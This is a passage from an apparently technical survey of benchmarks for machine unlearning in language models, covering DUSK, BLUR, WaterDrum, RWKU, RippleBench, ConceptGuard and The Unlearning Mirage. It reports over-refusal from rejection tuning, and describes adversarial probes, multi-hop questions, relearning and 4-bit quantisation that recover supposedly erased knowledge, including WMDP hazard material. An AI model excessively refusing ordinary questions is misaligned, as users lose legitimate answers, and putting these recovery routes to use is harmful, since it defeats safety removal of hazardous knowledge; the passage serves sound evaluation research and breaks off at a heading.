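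Comparing scores with a retain model's corrects for much of the problem, because shared facts raise the retain model's score too. The overlap causes problems when researchers treat a lower score as better no matter how low it falls. Lee and colleagues did this when they described methods that scored below the retain model on factual memory as performing exceptionally well.

### DUSK: separating shared from unique facts

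One response is to build the overlap on purpose, so that the correct outcome for every fact is known. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) invented 120 professors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. They then turned the profiles into five documents in different styles, including an interview, a feature story and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has twelve who appear in no other.

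When the forget set is one document, an unlearned model should lose the document's wording and the twelve professors found only in it, but keep the sixty it shares with other documents. Jeung and colleagues tested nine methods on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the ROUGE scores for some of them, along with an average over six general tests.

| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in the kept documents | General tests |
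|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retain model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

Gradient ascent removed more unique facts than any other method, but it also cut the score on shared facts by about half. The general tests barely detected this loss. Some loss of retained knowledge was inevitable, because Jeung and colleagues stopped each method only once its score on the kept documents had fallen below 70. But for eight of the nine methods, scores fell more on shared facts than on facts found only in the kept documents. The stopping rule doesn't explain this difference, which probably arose because the methods trained the model directly against text containing the shared facts.

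DUSK adds a measure called "retain deviation" to MUSE's privacy test. It runs the same membership test on the retained documents and takes the relative difference between the resulting AUC and the retain model's, ignoring the sign. This would expose the ruined gradient-ascent model in MUSE, which presumably predicted retained articles as poorly as everything else. One weakness is that the measure divides by the retain model's AUC. If the test separates that model's training text from unseen text almost perfectly, the AUC is close to zero and a tiny difference produces a very large deviation.

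The main drawback is a loss of realism. Every fact in DUSK occurs in one document or in all five, whereas a real news story might appear in two papers out of a hundred. After the deletion, four documents still contain each shared fact, which probably makes it easier to keep than most. Jeung and colleagues also needed four rounds of prompt changes to correct the invented professors, because GPT-4 at first gave nearly 40% of them the graduation year 2010 and made far too many of them Canadian.

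### BLUR: questions that mix both

In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) change the questions but not the training documents. They extend the paired-question experiment on TOFU to Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU (a benchmark about famous people), but not to MUSE. Each prompt joins a forget question to a retain question, for example one about what Harry sees in a magic mirror and one about a kingdom in *His Dark Materials*.

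Hu and colleagues score the unlearned model by how much of the wording of the original model's answer to the retain question it reproduces. After gradient ascent on the Harry Potter material, the score was 0.31 when the retain question was asked alone and 0.14 when it was paired. On WMDP, the score fell from 0.23 to 0.06. They conclude that popular methods lose retained knowledge when a prompt also involves forgotten material.

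The size of that loss is uncertain because they don't report the same score for the original model on the paired prompts. Any model may answer more briefly, or differently, when given two questions. In one of their examples, the original model describes Euler's theorem in terms of a prime number when asked about it alone, but begins quite differently when the question follows one about norovirus, so it would lose points too. Scores for the original model on the pairs would be easy to add.

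BLUR also extends the experiment that put "SARS-CoV-2" among the options of harmless exam questions. Hu and colleagues replace a wrong option with a random term from a long list of words common in the forget data. RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, while the accuracy of gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB stayed about level or improved slightly. The weakness therefore seems specific to RMU.

A third part of BLUR tests how easily further training brings the forgotten answers back. For this training, Hu and colleagues wrote texts that are related to the forget set to different degrees but don't contain the answers. In the Harry Potter model unlearned with NPO, overlap with the original answers rose from 0.28 to 0.49 after training on text about the character and to 0.33 after text about wizards and magic in general. It hardly rose after training on meaningless Latin filler.

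These additions take little work, since a language model can write the questions and nobody has to train a new retain model. But a joined prompt contains two separate facts, one to forget and one to keep, so it doesn't settle what should happen to a single fact with two sources. Hu and colleagues give a better example of that difficulty: whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. The question is medically harmless, but it concerns a toxin that could serve as a weapon. They leave such questions to future work.

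### WaterDrum: a mark for each owner

In *WaterDrum*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2025) try to detect whose copy of a text influenced the model. Each data owner has a secret key. Before training, software rewords the owner's text slightly so that the choice of words carries a statistical pattern tied to the key. A model trained on the text tends to reproduce the pattern in its answers, and anyone with the key can test for it. After successful unlearning, the forgotten owner's pattern should be gone from the answers, even if another owner's version of the same text is still in the training data.

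To test the idea, Lu and colleagues collected 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 20 subject areas, with each area standing for one owner. They made one owner's abstracts the forget set and trained retain models, sometimes after adding copies or paraphrases of the forgotten abstracts to the retain set. A good measure should score retained text higher than forgotten text. The table shows how often each measure did so for a random pair of one retained and one forgotten text, where 0.5 is chance.

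| Added to the retain set | ROUGE | MUSE's factual memory | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.334 | 0.492 | 0.957 |
| Paraphrases | 0.960 | 0.450 | 0.963 |
| Nothing | 0.974 | 0.491 | 0.965 |

On these abstracts, the watermark clearly beat ROUGE only when there were exact copies. On a version of TOFU, which has much shorter texts, paraphrases alone lowered ROUGE to 0.798, while the watermark scored 0.954.

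Lu and colleagues also retrained models on the retain set plus varying shares of the forget set. The watermark's strength rose almost exactly in proportion to the share included, so a reading of 0.3 would mean roughly 30% of the forget set still had an influence. MUSE's measures did much worse, partly because Lu and colleagues required every measure to start from zero without reference to a retain model, whereas MUSE's privacy formula is designed to subtract a nonzero starting point. The requirement is still reasonable for a company that can't afford to retrain.

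The check takes 0.015 seconds per answer, needs no graphics processor and works for an owner who can only send questions to the model. But the owner has to mark the text before anyone trains on it, which rules out existing models and everything already copied from the web. Marking also means letting software reword the text, which may suit news agencies but which few novelists would accept.

A watermark also can't show what the model knows. If the newspaper's mark has disappeared, the model may have kept Marrow's birthplace from the encyclopedia, as it should, or lost it. A watermark test for a shared fact would therefore need to be combined with ordinary questions like DUSK's. A company could also try to remove the mark by having its model rephrase answers. Lu and colleagues argue that their system withstands such attempts as long as the keys stay private, and they want a trusted third party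 to confirm the readings.

### A verdict that rounding reversed

Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantised models that had been unlearned on MUSE. The table shows their results on the news data for gradient ascent with retain training.

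| Model | Precision | Verbatim memory | Factual memory | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | Full | 0.0 | 28.9 | +87.1% | 34.2 |
| Unlearned model | 8-bit | 0.0 | 26.9 | +93.5% | 33.6 |
| Unlearned model | 4-bit | 25.0 | 50.1 | −99.1% | 47.7 |
| Target model | 4-bit | 34.2 | 54.4 | −99.8% | 48.2 |
| Retain model | 4-bit | 18.5 | 36.0 | −2.2% | 46.5 |

One model had forgotten too much at full precision but far too little after it was quantized to 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues estimate that models unlearned with methods that protect retained text kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

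The explanation is simple rounding. With N bits, each weight w becomes

Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1).

Suppose the largest weight is 200 and unlearning moves another weight from 30 to 33. (Real weights are much smaller, but only the proportions matter.) With 4 bits, Δ is 25 and both values become 25, so the change vanishes. With 8 bits, Δ is about 1.56 and they become 29.7 and 32.8. Unlearning methods make small changes to limit damage to the rest of the model. The learning rate in MUSE was 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate Meta used to train Llama-3-8B.

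The privacy measure seems to have worked properly, since the retain model's score moved by only about two points. The reversal shows that a large positive score does not guarantee that unlearning will survive quantisation. The model that scored +87% still had the knowledge in its weights, and the change that suppressed it was too small to survive rounding. Anyone with a copy of the weights could undo the unlearning by quantising them, even by accident. A MUSE score therefore describes the model at one precision, and a benchmark should repeat the test at whatever precision people will use. OpenUnlearning later included quantisation when it scored how robust the metrics are.

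Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent the reversal by using a higher learning rate and updating only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. On the MUSE books data, this kept the verbatim memory score at 0.0 after 4-bit rounding, compared with 17.9 without the change. But even at full precision, the model's score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a test of truthfulness and from 6.7 to zero on general trivia.

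## RWKU: real people, and neighbouring facts as controls

TOFU and DUSK use invented people, so their builders could decide which facts belonged to whom. A model's knowledge of a real person overlaps with its knowledge of films, books and other people, so removing what it knows about the person can damage the rest. *RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measures this damage directly. Its forget set covers 200 famous people, and its neighbour set covers topics closely linked to them.

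### Choosing the people and writing the probes

Jin and colleagues wanted facts that most models had already learned, so that nobody would have to fine-tune a model on them first. They took a ranking of the most famous people of all time from the polling company YouGov, matched the names to Wikipedia articles and kept the 200 people whose articles had the most page views. To check that models already knew about these people, they had Phi-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 continue passages about them. The models reproduced these passages more accurately than passages from little-read articles or from articles too new for the models to have seen.

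They then wrote the forget probes in three steps.

1. GPT-4 read passages from each person's Wikipedia article and wrote more questions and answers than the benchmark needed.
2. Llama 3 8B answered the questions, and Jin and colleagues discarded those it got wrong.
3. Students checked the format and type of the remaining probes by hand.

This left 13,131 forget probes, or about 66 per person. For the neighbour set, Jin and colleagues followed the links in each person's Wikipedia article and filtered the linked topics by popularity and, using GPT-4, by their relation to the person. They produced another 11,379 probes about these topics in much the same way.

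The second step guarantees prior knowledge of the facts only in the model used for filtering. Before unlearning, the chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 76.4 on direct questions about the famous people, while the smaller Phi-3 Mini scored 47.4. Researchers who use another model should repeat the filtering, or at least report each drop relative to that model's starting score.

### A name and no documents

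RWKU supplies the original model, a person's name and a short description to distinguish them from others with the same name. Jin and colleagues leave out forget data and retain data for several reasons. Forget data may contain private or copyrighted text, and supplying it again could leak it. A model usually learns a fact about a famous person from many documents, and finding them all would be close to impossible. A small retain set might also differ from the original training data in ways that harm the model.

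Most unlearning methods still need text to train on, so Jin and colleagues had the original model write short biographies of the person and used these as forget data. They compared the biographies with Wikipedia passages, using gradient ascent on all of Llama 3's weights. The overall score on the forget probes fell from 79.6 to about 41 or 42 with either source. The neighbour score fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with the biographies and to 68.1 with Wikipedia, about twice as large a drop. Jin and colleagues suggest that much of the text in the Wikipedia passages had little to do with the person.

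### What the probes ask

| Type | Number | Example for Stephen King |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 3,268 | King was born in ___, Maine (Portland) |
| Direct question | 2,879 | What pseudonym has King used? (Richard Bachman) |
| Adversarial question | 6,984 | The same question, followed by "The answer is:" |
| Neighbour, fill in the blank | 5,846 | ___ Kubrick directed the film *The Shining* (Stanley) |
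| Neighbour, direct question | 5,533 | In which hotel does the film take place? (the Overlook) |

The adversarial questions are query variations designed to draw out a fact that the model seems to have forgotten. There are nine kinds:

- an instruction or request placed before the question
- an encouraging phrase after it, such as "Sure, here is the answer"
- a role for the model to play, such as a historian
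- multiple choice
- a reversed question, to which the answer is the person's name
- an alias or synonym in place of a key term
- background information about the person
- a solved example about the same person
- another language

RWKU scores all of these probes by ROUGE-L recall. On Llama 3, the added instructions, encouraging phrases, multiple choice and reversed questions were the most effective at recovering answers. RWKU also includes four membership inference tests, which compare passages about the person with unrelated passages.

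### The general controls

RWKU uses five existing tests to check abilities that have nothing to do with the forgotten person.

| Ability | Test | Items per person | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 171 | Chooses answers to exam questions |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | 81 | Works through problems step by step |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 50 | Chooses between true answers and common falsehoods |
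| Factuality | TriviaQA | 100 | Writes short answers to trivia questions |
| Fluency | AlpacaEval | 50 | Responds to everyday instructions |

The samples are small because Jin and colleagues ran unlearning for 100 people, one at a time, and repeated the whole evaluation for each. One changed answer on TruthfulQA moves the score for that person by two points, so only the averages across people are informative.

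The fluency score measures how varied the model's two- and three-word sequences are, which helps detect repetition. However, a model that strings together random words would also score well, because the score does not depend on whether the text makes sense.

### Control tasks at three distances

Jin and colleagues illustrate the neighbour set with *The Shining*. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the novel's author, but it should still be able to identify Jack Nicholson as the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. A benchmark builder can choose control questions at three distances from the forgotten material, and a drop in scores at each distance points to a different kind of damage.

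| Distance | Control question when the target is King | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring facts | Who played Jack Torrance in *The Shining*? | The method also removed or blocked things connected with King |
| The same field | Who wrote *Dracula*? | The method affected novelists in general, or questions about them |
| Unrelated abilities | What is 15% of 80? | The method damaged the model as a whole |

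The scores are most useful together. If only the neighbour score falls, the method was imprecise but left the model's other abilities intact. If all three fall by a similar amount, the model has become worse at everything, so the neighbour score is little evidence of how precise the method was. A builder with only the neighbour set could not tell these cases apart.

RWKU tests neighbouring facts and unrelated abilities but has no separate set of questions from the same field as its targets. TOFU has questions about real authors as a same-field control for its invented authors. For WMDP, the biology and computing subjects in MMLU, its main control, serve the same purpose.

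A control question can also resemble the forgotten material in its syntax. Bushipaka and colleagues (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, distinguish neighbours with a direct link to the target, neighbours that share an attribute such as a profession, and questions with similar syntax. They cite earlier work in which unlearning affected the syntactically similar questions most. A method trained against "Where was Stephen King born?" might therefore weaken the answer to "Where was Marie Curie born?", although the two people have little in common. Without such questions, a benchmark builder could mistake an effect of wording for damage to the model's knowledge of a subject.

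RWKU chooses neighbours partly by GPT-4's judgement, which another researcher might find hard to reproduce. *Opt-Out* (2024) uses a stricter rule to choose ten neighbours for each person, which it uses as retain data. It takes the ten people whose Wikipedia articles link to and from that person's article and were viewed most over the past three years. Anyone can apply this rule, but it excludes films such as *The Shining*.

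### How a distant control hides damage

The results for Llama 3 show why a builder needs the neighbour set. The table gives scores averaged over 100 people the model was meant to forget. "Prompt instruction" means telling the model to behave as if it had never heard of the person, without changing its weights. "Rejection tuning" means training the model to answer questions about the person with phrases such as "I do not know the answer".

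| Model | Questions about the person | Questions about neighbours | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.4 | 85.3 | 65.7 | 53.5 |
| Prompt instruction | 1.9 | 46.5 | 63.6 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 73.6 | 64.9 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 41.2 |
| Rejection tuning | 13.4 | 45.6 | 65.4 | 59.3 |

Rejection tuning lowered the MMLU score by only 0.3 points and raised the TriviaQA score. But it cut the score on direct questions about neighbouring facts by almost half.

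This probably did not show up in MMLU scores because few MMLU questions are about actors, films or novelists, and because its multiple-choice scoring, like WMDP's, does not detect refusals.

On the fill-in-the-blank probes, rejection tuning lowered the neighbour score only from 95.6 to 86.9, which suggests that the model had kept most of the neighbouring facts. It had probably learned to refuse anything that looked like a question about the person or the person's surroundings. It had not forgotten much about the person either, as its score on the blanks about them fell from 85.9 to 72.7. Testing neighbouring facts in more than one format can therefore help separate lost knowledge from excessive refusal.

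Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, found a similar pattern with a newer system called MAGE. Given a name, MAGE questions the model about that person and turns the answers into forget data. After unlearning with NPO on these data, the overall forget score on RWKU fell from 0.68 to 0.33. The neighbour score fell from 0.69 to 0.40, while MMLU barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41. This time TriviaQA did show the damage, falling from 0.41 to 0.17, perhaps because the model has to write its answers.

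### RippleBench: damage as a curve

Three distances are a coarse scale, and most damage may lie somewhere between them. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure it as a continuous curve. For each distance x from the forgotten topic, they calculate

R(x) = average over topics at distance x of (original model's accuracy − unlearned model's accuracy).

Suppose the original model answers 80% of questions correctly at each of two distances. If the unlearned model answers 50% correctly at the nearer distance and 78% at the farther one, R is 30 points at the nearer distance and 2 points at the farther one.

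The benchmark starts from WMDP's biology questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the 1,273 questions to 584 topics, and a search system found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each topic. Claude then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them, which gave 352,961 different questions. Distance can be an article's place in the search results or a similarity score between two articles. It could also be the number of links between two topics in a knowledge graph. For the influenza B virus, the search results run roughly as follows.

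| Place in the results | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particles |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Over 500 | Lists of films, a cyberattack on the British Library |

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight lowered accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth with ELM, but gradient difference and TAR, a tamper-resistance method, caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier MMLU tests of the same unlearned models had shown little loss.

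The curve seems to depend mainly on the method. ELM's curve was nearly the same on four model families, and RMU's was on the two for which Rinberg and colleagues list results. A benchmark builder with a small computing budget could therefore learn a good deal from testing each method on one model.

Paid participants on a crowdsourcing site helped to check the distances. When one topic was among the ten closest to the target and the other was far away, they identified the closer one 85–97% of the time. When both were far away, they did no better than chance. Broad bands of the ranking are therefore meaningful, but the difference between 600th and 700th place is not. How quickly relevance falls with rank also depends on the topic. Article 400 for influenza may still be relevant, while article 50 for a small ethnic group may not be. Shared names can also bring in unrelated articles, as when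 a search for the herbicide Agent Orange finds a punk band of the same name.

The curve is harder to interpret because most questions count at several distances, with each appearing about eight times on average. An article that is far from anthrax, for example, may be close to influenza. The methods tried to remove all of these topics at once, so some of the apparent damage far from one target may be damage close to another. Counting each question only at its shortest distance, an alternative that Rinberg and colleagues mention, would avoid this.

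The correct answer is also B or C in 82% of cases. A broken model that always chose C would score 44%, and one that always chose D would score 8%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons, since both models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change the model's tendency to choose particular letters. Shuffling the options would solve the problem.

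Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and take it as evidence that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. But experts wrote the WMDP questions to test specialist knowledge, while the new ones test encyclopedia facts that a model can learn from many sources. Part of the gap is also desirable if the model is meant to keep ordinary biology. Rinberg and colleagues do not prescribe an ideal curve, so a builder still has to decide where forgetting should stop.

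### Searching for knowledge holes

Any fixed list of control questions can miss what a particular method has broken. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, search for such damage automatically. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and whose answer is not in the forget data.

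In one of the two search methods, a language model takes keywords from the forget data and writes harmless "adjacent" questions about them. If a harmful text explains how to mix two chemicals, an adjacent question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. These questions don't depend on the unlearned model.

For "latent" questions, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that meets a goal. They train a copy of Llama 2 to write questions that the unlearned model can't answer. A judge model gives each attempt a reward:

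- 0 if the question is invalid
- 10 if the question is valid and the answer is gibberish
- from 0 to 9 for any other answer to a valid question, with more points for a worse answer

An extra reward for variety discourages the question writer from repeating one successful question. Ko and colleagues keep only the questions that earned a 10. In both searches, GPT-4o mini then removes invalid questions and any answerable from the forget data.

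They tested RMU on WMDP's biology data, and three other methods on 50 harmful samples from PKU-SafeRLHF. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Each cell below gives the score before and after unlearning, except in the last column, which gives the share of latent questions that scored 1 afterwards.

| Method | Adjacent questions | MT-Bench | MMLU | Latent questions scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
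| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 7.3 → 7.0 | 58.5 → 57.4 | 98.7% |
| NPO with retain training | 7.3 → 3.7 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 82.3% |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 7.3 → 2.3 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 89.4% |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 89.4% |

The damage barely showed in MMLU scores but showed partly in scores on MT-Bench, where the model writes its answers. TruthfulQA scores rose for the three methods tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, but those methods had used TruthfulQA as retain data, so it was not an independent control.

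The figure of 98.7% represents 74 out of 75 questions, which Ko and colleagues had kept because the unlearned model answered them with gibberish. It shows that such questions exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The adjacent questions give a fairer estimate, because nobody chose them for the model's failures. Of the answers to these, 45.7% received the lowest score after RMU and 75.2% after gradient ascent. For example, RMU's model could not coherently answer how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine.

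The holes were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model further on the questions they had found, using a penalty that kept its answers close to the original model's. The adjacent score returned to 7.2, but the share of harmful responses rose from zero to 90%. They also added the questions to the retain data and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds, the adjacent score went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7, and the search found new holes each time.

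A benchmark can't rank methods by their latent holes, because each model gets questions written to exploit its own weaknesses. The search is better suited to auditing a model before release. The adjacent questions are the same for every method tested on the same forget data, so a benchmark could include them as a control task.

### ConceptGuard: the same concept in two contexts

RWKU's neighbour questions cover different facts from its forget questions. With hazardous knowledge, however, the same concept may be harmful in one request and useful in another. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests whether a model can distinguish the two kinds of request. For example, a model might have to refuse to write a fraudulent message for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up secrets) but still teach employees how to recognise one.

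Kale and Harris started with a public collection of harmful requests and GPT-3.5's responses to them. GPT-5 labelled the concept behind each request, then wrote a harmless request about the same concept and a response of similar length. Two graduate students checked samples of the labels and the harmless text. This produced 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, most often cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation.

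They fine-tuned models on both halves of the pairs and then tried to unlearn the harmful half. GPT-5.4 scored the responses to new requests for harmfulness and helpfulness, and the main measure is the difference:

contextual separation = average helpfulness − average harmfulness.

Kale and Harris also trained a retain model on the harmless half alone. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

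| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Retain model | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Gradient ascent would score best on a test that measured only harmfulness, but it made the model unhelpful on the same concepts. RMU had the highest separation score of the four methods, though it was half the retain model's. On another model, Qwen 2.5, RMU's separation score rose from 0.26 with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 with 32 billion. Results also differed greatly between concepts. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. An average over all concepts can therefore hide a serious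 failure on one.

GPT-3.5 wrote all of the harmful responses in the pairs and GPT-5 wrote all of the harmless ones, so a method could learn to separate two writing styles instead of two purposes. Having one model write both halves of each pair would remove this clue. Kale and Harris left out inherently malicious topics such as bioterrorism, so the results apply to harms like fraud and disinformation.

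### Who decides what counts as a neighbour?

ConceptGuard has a retain model because its facts were added by fine-tuning. RWKU has neither a retain model nor forget data, so the boundary of its neighbour set is arbitrary, and the objection from Thaker and colleagues to loosely specified targets applies. They point out that neither RWKU's baseline methods nor a later method did well on the forget set and the neighbour set at once, though they accept that doing so may be possible.

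Jin and colleagues chose people as targets partly because they expected clear boundaries, but the boundaries are unclear in some of their own examples. In one forget probe, the model must name the author of *Lord of the Flies*, described there as an early influence on Stephen King. A model that had forgotten only King should still answer William Golding, yet RWKU would count that correct answer as failed unlearning. In a neighbour probe, the model must supply a missing word in the title of the novella behind the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. King wrote that novella, so this probe could reasonably go in the forget set.

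The reply is that RWKU's deletion requests resemble real ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that a person should only have to give a name or a short description. A name is easy to check, but a company would struggle to tell whether an uploaded file of private facts contains another person's data or a hidden attack on the model. Uploading the file also risks leaking the facts again.

This is a good reason to give the method only a name, but it does not settle which facts the name covers. A company that received such a request would have to decide that itself, and a benchmark builder has to decide it before writing the probes.

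The poor scores are also only weak evidence that the task is impossible. RMU also failed the test with invented people in *Forget What Comes Next*, but another method passed it, so a low score can simply mean that the method is poor. Facts about real people depend on one another more than facts about invented people do, so RWKU may still contain some contradictory demands.

A builder could reduce these by publishing a rule, such as "forget any fact that can't be stated without mentioning King". Under this rule, the model should keep the fact of Golding's authorship. Two people could then sort every probe independently, and the builder could report separately on the probes they disagree about. This revision would still be useful because researchers continue to test new methods on RWKU, as Yüce and colleagues did in June 2026. Jin and colleagues have also collected 100 historical events as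 further targets. Events will need their own rule, because a war or an election involves many people whom the model should still know.

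## The Unlearning Mirage: test questions generated from the model's own knowledge

RWKU uses the same questions for every model, although two models may have learned quite different facts about Stephen King. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates its questions from the answers the target model gave about a person before unlearning. Many of these are multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by linking two or more facts. An unlearned model may fail on "Who wrote *The Shining*?" but still name King when asked who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance.

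### From answers to a graph of facts

The framework stores what the model knows as a knowledge graph. The nodes are people, works and places, and the links are the relations between them. The procedure has five steps.

1. The target model answers a range of questions about the person, from a basic introduction to little-known details.
2. A language model splits the answers into facts with three parts, such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*).
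3. Each new name becomes the subject of further questions, so the graph grows outward from King to his books and then to their characters.
4. The target model rates how relevant each fact is to King. This removes generic nodes such as "books" and marks the facts that should disappear along with him.
5. The target model also judges whether two names, such as "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King", mean the same person. If so, the software merges the nodes.

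The method does not check the facts against an outside source, so if the model confidently states something false about King, that claim enters the graph and counts as knowledge in the test. This is defensible when the goal is privacy, since people may also want a model to stop repeating false claims about them.

Without a limit, the third step would soon produce thousands of nodes. Shah and colleagues therefore shrink each new layer by a decay factor α. If the first layer has b₀ nodes, layer i has b₀ · αⁱ, and the total up to depth d is

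N = b₀ · (1 − α^(d+1)) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.8, they report an average of 57.6 nodes at depth 1, 103.7 at depth 2 and 140.5 at depth 3 for RWKU's people. These totals fit the formula if b₀ is 57.6:

- 57.6
- 57.6 + 46.1 = 103.7
- 57.6 + 46.1 + 36.9 = 140.5 (after rounding)

In the formula, however, these are depths 0, 1 and 2, so the reported depths are off by one. With d = 3, the formula gives 170 nodes, and the total could never exceed 57.6 / (1 − 0.8) = 288 at any depth. The reported averages match the formula to the decimal, which suggests that the decay factor set the size of the graphs and the model had not run out of facts.

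Each node takes at least three calls to a language model, and a whole graph took between 228 and 1,942 calls. A researcher has to build the graph only once for each person and target model, and can then use it to test any number of unlearning methods.

### The questions

Shah and colleagues follow paths through the graph to write questions about what the model should forget and what it should keep.

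| Kind of question | Example | Should the unlearned model know? |
|---|---|---|
| One hop | Who wrote *The Shining*? | No |
| Two hops | Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance? | No |
| Three hops | Who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance? | No |
| One fact away | Who is the protagonist of *The Shining*? | Yes |
| Two facts away | What was Jack Torrance's occupation? | Yes |
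| Same relation, other person | Who is Jack Torrance's wife? | Yes |

They draw 100 questions of each kind at random and, as in RWKU, keep only those that the target model answers correctly.

The three-hop questions mix two tests. In the example above, King is an intermediate link and the answer is Tabitha King. In another three-hop example, about the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel, the answer is King himself. A model might fail to produce King's name but still use the connection to identify his wife, so a benchmark builder would learn more by scoring the two types separately.

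### More hops, more correct answers

Shah and colleagues tested twelve methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using people from RWKU. The methods included gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, each with and without protection for retained text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Kind of question | Before unlearning | Average after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| One hop | 98.6 | 20.1 |
| Two hops | 97.2 | 27.0 |
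| Three hops | 84.1 | 33.9 |
| One fact away | 98.9 | 61.7 |
| Two facts away | 98.1 | 67.7 |
| Same relation, other person | 99.1 | 76.5 |

Accuracy on the forgotten material rose with every added hop for all twelve methods. The best method overall, ULD, cut accuracy to 11.2% on one-hop questions but only to 28.1% on three-hop ones, so a test with only direct questions would miss more than half of the leakage. On average, accuracy also rose with each hop for two other models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2 8B, and for Llama on TOFU's invented authors.

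Replacing the names in the middle of a two-hop question with aliases raised accuracy by another 2.4 points, to 29.4%. The increase was small but occurred with every method. Prompting the model to work through the question step by step made almost no difference.

Results on the control questions confirm that damage is usually worst close to the target. When prompted to forget the person, the model had 93.4% accuracy on the same relations elsewhere but only 34.2% on facts one step away from the target. Gradient ascent with retain training was an exception, doing slightly more damage two steps away than one.

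These results cover at most six people. Each run unlearned 1% of the targets, or two of RWKU's 200 people, and the published scores average three runs. All twelve methods were also tested on the same people and questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across twelve separate experiments would be.

The scores before unlearning are also puzzling. The filter keeps only questions the target model answers correctly, so the model should score 100%, but it scores 84.1% on three hops. Perhaps these scores date from before the filtering. If not, accuracy after unlearning rises even more steeply with each hop when measured as a share of the original accuracy, from 20% on one hop to 40% on three.

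### Why a longer question might work better

Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's layers using PatchScopes, a technique that inserts the activations from one layer into a simple prompt and lets the model put them into words. For the direct question about *The Shining*, King's name emerged in the middle layers. For the two-hop question, the book emerged in layers 1–11 and King in layers 12–32. After unlearning, the direct question almost never produced King, but the two-hop question still produced the book and then King.

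"The Unlearning Mirage" proposes that unlearning disrupts the main route to a direct answer and leaves later routes intact. The evidence is a single example, chosen because the model failed the direct question but answered the two-hop question correctly, and the paper describes the analysis as qualitative. Layers 12–32 also include the middle of the model, so the two routes are not clearly separate.

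A simpler possibility is that the model answers without the chain, because it has learned a direct association between Jack Torrance and Stephen King from the many texts that mention both. The supposed two-hop question would then test another one-hop fact, which the forget data may never have covered. Longer questions also contain more clues, so someone who has forgotten the book's title could still recognise King from a haunted hotel and its winter caretaker.

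Some correct answers may also be guesses. The Unlearning Mirage reports no retain-model results for the authors in the TOFU dataset, so it is unclear how much of the 33.7% accuracy on three-hop questions about them comes from knowledge that survived unlearning.

### Agreement with the fixed benchmarks

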